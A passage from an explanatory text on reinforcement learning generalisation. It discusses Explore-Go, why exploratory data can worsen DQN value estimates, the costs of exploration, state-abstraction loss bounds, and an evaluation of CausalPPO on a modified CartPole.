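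STA also requires resetting the environment to an exact earlier state. A simulator can restore every joint angle and velocity, but nobody can return a real humanoid robot to the middle of a stride. Lan and colleagues leave open how to find recoverable states that the agent has never visited, and how to certify that an agent will not fail in any of them.

### Explore-Go

Explore-Go, a method by Weltevrede and colleagues, reaches varied starting states by acting, so it does not need to restore earlier ones. Each training episode has two phases:

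1. The program draws a number k at random between 0 and a maximum K. For k steps, an exploration policy controls the agent. It ignores the task's rewards and seeks new situations, or simply acts at random if the environment is easy to explore.
2. The main policy takes over and treats the current state as the start of its episode. It trains only on what happens from then on.

Testing has no exploration phase. The main policy trains on data it collected itself, so the method works with both DQN and on-policy algorithms such as PPO.

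Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cross-shaped grid that has a goal at its centre. In each of four training tasks, the agent starts at the end of a different arm, and the background has a different colour. The shortest route leads straight to the centre, so on that route the colour always predicts the best action. For example, if the agent starts at the top when the background is blue, it can learn that blue means "move down" and ignore its position.

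This rule is wrong in other states of the same task. The agent can also move directly from the end of one arm to the end of the next, so it could be in the right-hand arm with a blue background, where it should move left. If each arm is two cells long, as the 5 × 5 grid suggests, there are 32 reachable combinations of cell and colour, not counting the goal. The best routes visit only eight of them. When each episode starts with up to eight random steps, the agent begins in many of the others, so colour no longer predicts the best action.

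The researchers then tested the agents on a white background, which never occurs in training. Over 100 random seeds, ordinary PPO solved the training tasks but could not reliably reach the goal on white. PPO with Explore-Go learned more slowly, but it eventually reached similar training performance and did significantly better on white.

The correlation in this example arose because the researchers matched colours to starting arms and the agent's policy never changed arms. The agent could have broken the correlation by behaving differently, as in the T-Maze. But no policy can turn the background white, so the test measures generalisation to unreachable states. Weltevrede and colleagues compare the effect to data augmentation, in which a developer adds altered copies of training images, such as copies with new backgrounds, and keeps the correct answers the same. Exploration produces similar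 variations without anyone specifying them.

The larger test used Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms joined by narrow doorways. The agent sees the whole grid and has to reach a goal that may be in another room. It trained on 200 layouts and was tested on 200 unreachable ones, whose doorway positions had not occurred in training. Explore-Go improved average test performance over 20 seeds with both DQN and PPO, although PPO did somewhat worse in training with it.

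Results in other environments were less consistent. In a first-person maze where the goal had four possible positions in training and 14 in testing, Explore-Go clearly improved test performance. In two simulated control tasks, it gave at most a slight advantage when the agent received exact readings. When the agent received images instead, the improvement was significant in one of the two tasks. An earlier paper on the method, *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024), tested it on the 16 Procgen games. Compared with PPO, the method showed no significant difference in eleven games, looked better in three and looked slightly worse in two. The researchers suspected that their exploration policy had not found varied enough starting states. In the three games where the method looked better, other objects move by themselves, so the situation changes even if the player hardly moves.

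Explore-Go would need a change before it could help in the T-Maze. When an agent relies on memory, the method erases its history at the end of the exploration phase. In the T-Maze, this would erase the signal, so the main policy would start partway through the maze with no record of which goal was correct. Keeping the history from the exploration phase would solve this. In Diversion, where the agent always observes its position, the method should work as it is, since exploration would often take the agent into the bottom row.

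### Why more exploration can worsen value estimates

Exploratory data can contain states the agent needs to learn about, but the training targets for those states may be inaccurate. If the agent has rarely tried the actions available in the next state, DQN computes its target from value estimates based on little data.

Suppose a random move in Four Rooms takes the agent to a position where the best possible value is 0.9. The agent has tried none of the three actions there, and the network's estimates are 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. DQN uses the highest, so with γ = 0.99 the target for the random move is 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.09. This is more than the agent can receive, because reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the agent instead followed its own policy from that position to the goal, the reward would correct the estimates along the way.

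Weltevrede and colleagues measured this effect by comparing a DQN agent's value estimates with the optimal values in every reachable state of Four Rooms. When they added a small share of random moves to the replay buffer, test performance improved slightly, but the average value error grew. The extra states apparently weakened some misleading correlations, while the wrong targets may have created others. For example, a network may have to memorise a particular combination of position and background to fit a wrong value for it.

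They also tested continuous exploration, in which many copies of the agent collect data and some keep exploring strongly throughout training. It covered more of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go, but its value estimates were less accurate and it did worse in the test. When they raised the weight on exploration in ordinary DQN from 0.01 to 0.5, the replay buffer became more diverse, but the value estimates did not improve and test performance remained below that of Explore-Go.

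In a further experiment, Weltevrede and colleagues kept Explore-Go's varied starts but also trained the main agent on the data from the exploration phase. Value error rose and test performance fell. This supports their decision to discard those data, although the extra data also took up buffer space that the agent's own attempts would have filled. They acknowledge that their results do not fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

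In the mazes of Suau and colleagues, a large buffer of old, partly random data protected DQN from policy confounding. Those mazes are tiny, so random play would have tried most actions in most cells many times. In a larger environment, exploration leaves more states that the agent has visited only once or twice, so more of the training targets are guesses.

### What wider experience costs

Exploration in a real environment can cause damage. Suau and colleagues note that agents in safety-critical applications have to stay within certain limits, which may prevent them from getting the experience they lack. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes unrestricted trial and error in the real world as infeasible, so some training has to take place beforehand. Exploration is safe in a simulator, but making the simulator match reality exactly is extremely difficult.

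Noise can also change which policy is best. Suau and colleagues cite the textbook example of an agent that walks along a cliff. Suppose that each step costs 1 and a fall costs 100. The shortest route has ten steps along the edge, and a route further from the edge takes two more steps. Without noise, the agent should walk along the edge. Now suppose that the environment replaces each action, with probability q, by a random move in one of four directions. Each step along the edge then carries a q/4 chance of a fall, so the expected cost of falling is about

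10 × q/4 × 100 = 250q

This exceeds the penalty for the two extra steps once q is above 0.8 per cent. With the 20 per cent override from the PPO experiments, the agent would fall on about 40 per cent of its trips along the edge (1 − 0.95¹⁰). It would learn to take the longer route and keep taking it after the noise stopped.

The agent's own random choices have the same effect on PPO, which learns the value of the policy it follows, including those choices. DQN's target uses the value of the best next action, so DQN can still learn the shorter route while it explores. Explore-Go largely avoids the problem for both algorithms because its random steps come before the part of the episode that the main policy learns from.

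Wider experience also takes extra time. In Four Rooms, K was 50, so the exploration phase could use an average of 25 steps per episode that did not train the main agent. Weltevrede and colleagues counted these steps in their comparisons, so Explore-Go did better with less training data. With PPO, it also needed a second network to control the exploration, which added computation.

No amount of exploration can cover every state of a complex environment. Amidar has 88 line segments, each either filled or not, which gives up to 2⁸⁸ or about 3 × 10²⁶ patterns even before counting the positions of the player and enemies. Mustakim and Lehnert derive a limit on how much an agent can lose in situations it has not met. If it acts perfectly in every history it has seen, its loss is at most

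(share of time in unseen histories) × (highest possible return) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the last factor is 100. Once the agent spends 1 per cent of its time in unseen histories, the formula allows for the loss of the entire return. This is a worst case, but it shows why an agent has to treat some new situations like ones it already knows.

### Constraining the representation instead

Mustakim and Lehnert argue for sorting histories into a small number of abstract states. If an agent trains for T steps and has n abstract states, one term in their limit on its loss grows with

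(n − 1) / (T + n − 1)

This term reflects abstract states that the agent did not encounter in training. With T = 1,000, it is about 0.01 for ten abstract states and 0.5 for a thousand. Another term grows when there are too few abstract states, because the agent then merges situations that require different actions. The calculation assumes that the frequencies of abstract states in training and testing are drawn at random, with every distribution equally likely. An agent that has settled on one route does not fit this assumption well.

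How a program decides which states to merge therefore matters. Mustakim and Lehnert's measure compares the rewards and transitions of the original states with those of the merged state, and weights each error by how often a policy visits that state and takes that action. For rewards, the total error is

Σ (frequency of s and a) × |actual reward − reward assigned to the merged state|

This allows much more compression than a rule that limits the error in every state, but the result depends on the policy. Their example is a long row of cells with a reward at the left end. The measure permits merging the entire row into a single state under a policy that always moves right, because the agent never receives the reward, but not under a policy that moves left.

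The measure can fail in the same way in the T-Maze. While the agent rarely reaches the green goal after a purple signal, merging the two signals there adds almost no weighted error, just as ignoring the signal barely affects a network's training error. The error becomes large once something sends the agent to the green goal regardless of the signal. Mustakim and Lehnert's guarantee does not justify this merger, because it weights errors by how often the best policy and the learned policy visit each state under test conditions. But a developer usually does not know those frequencies during training.

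Other similarity measures compare states only by what happens when the agent takes its usual action. Suppose the office robot can see whether the printer-room door is open. On coffee errands it takes the corridor, so the door affects neither its reward nor its next position. Such a measure would merge "door open" with "door closed", and the robot would lack this information if the corridor were blocked and it needed another route.

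A Markov representation would distinguish the two door states, but Suau and colleagues point out that computing one is usually intractable. The computation would also require a model of the environment or data on actions the agent does not normally take.

### CausalPPO received the right features in advance

If a designer already knows which inputs matter, the simplest constraint is to hide the rest. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues do this in a method they call CausalPPO. They tested it on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, by adding eight extra inputs to the four physical readings for the cart and pole. The extra inputs revealed the best action during training but were random noise in the test. Ordinary PPO received all twelve inputs, while CausalPPO received only the four physical ones. The table gives the average returns.

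| Version of the task | CausalPPO, training | CausalPPO, test | PPO, training | PPO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pole | 500 | 500 | 416 | 15 |
| Long pole | 487 | 487 | 460 | 23 |
| Heavy pole | 346 | 347 | 490 | 14 |

The results show how badly PPO can fail when it relies on a shortcut, but not that CausalPPO can identify one, because the researchers chose its inputs. CausalPPO is ordinary PPO applied to ordinary CartPole, so changing eight inputs that it never receives cannot affect it. The reported reduction of 99.8 to 100 per cent in the gap between training and test performance follows from this choice of inputs.

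Hiding inputs can also make learning harder. With the heavy pole, CausalPPO reached a training return of only 346 in 50,000 steps, compared with 490 for PPO with the shortcut. The comparison would be more informative if it included a method that received all twelve inputs and had to learn which to ignore.

Nor would hiding inputs help the T-Maze agent, which needs both its location and the signal.

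Da Costa Cunha and colleagues acknowledge that causal methods are less useful when nobody knows the causal structure or can infer it from the data. More exploration would probably not have revealed that structure in their version of CartPole, because the eight added inputs indicated the best action whatever the agent did. To find the four useful readings by itself, an agent would need some training data in which the added inputs no longer matched the best action.
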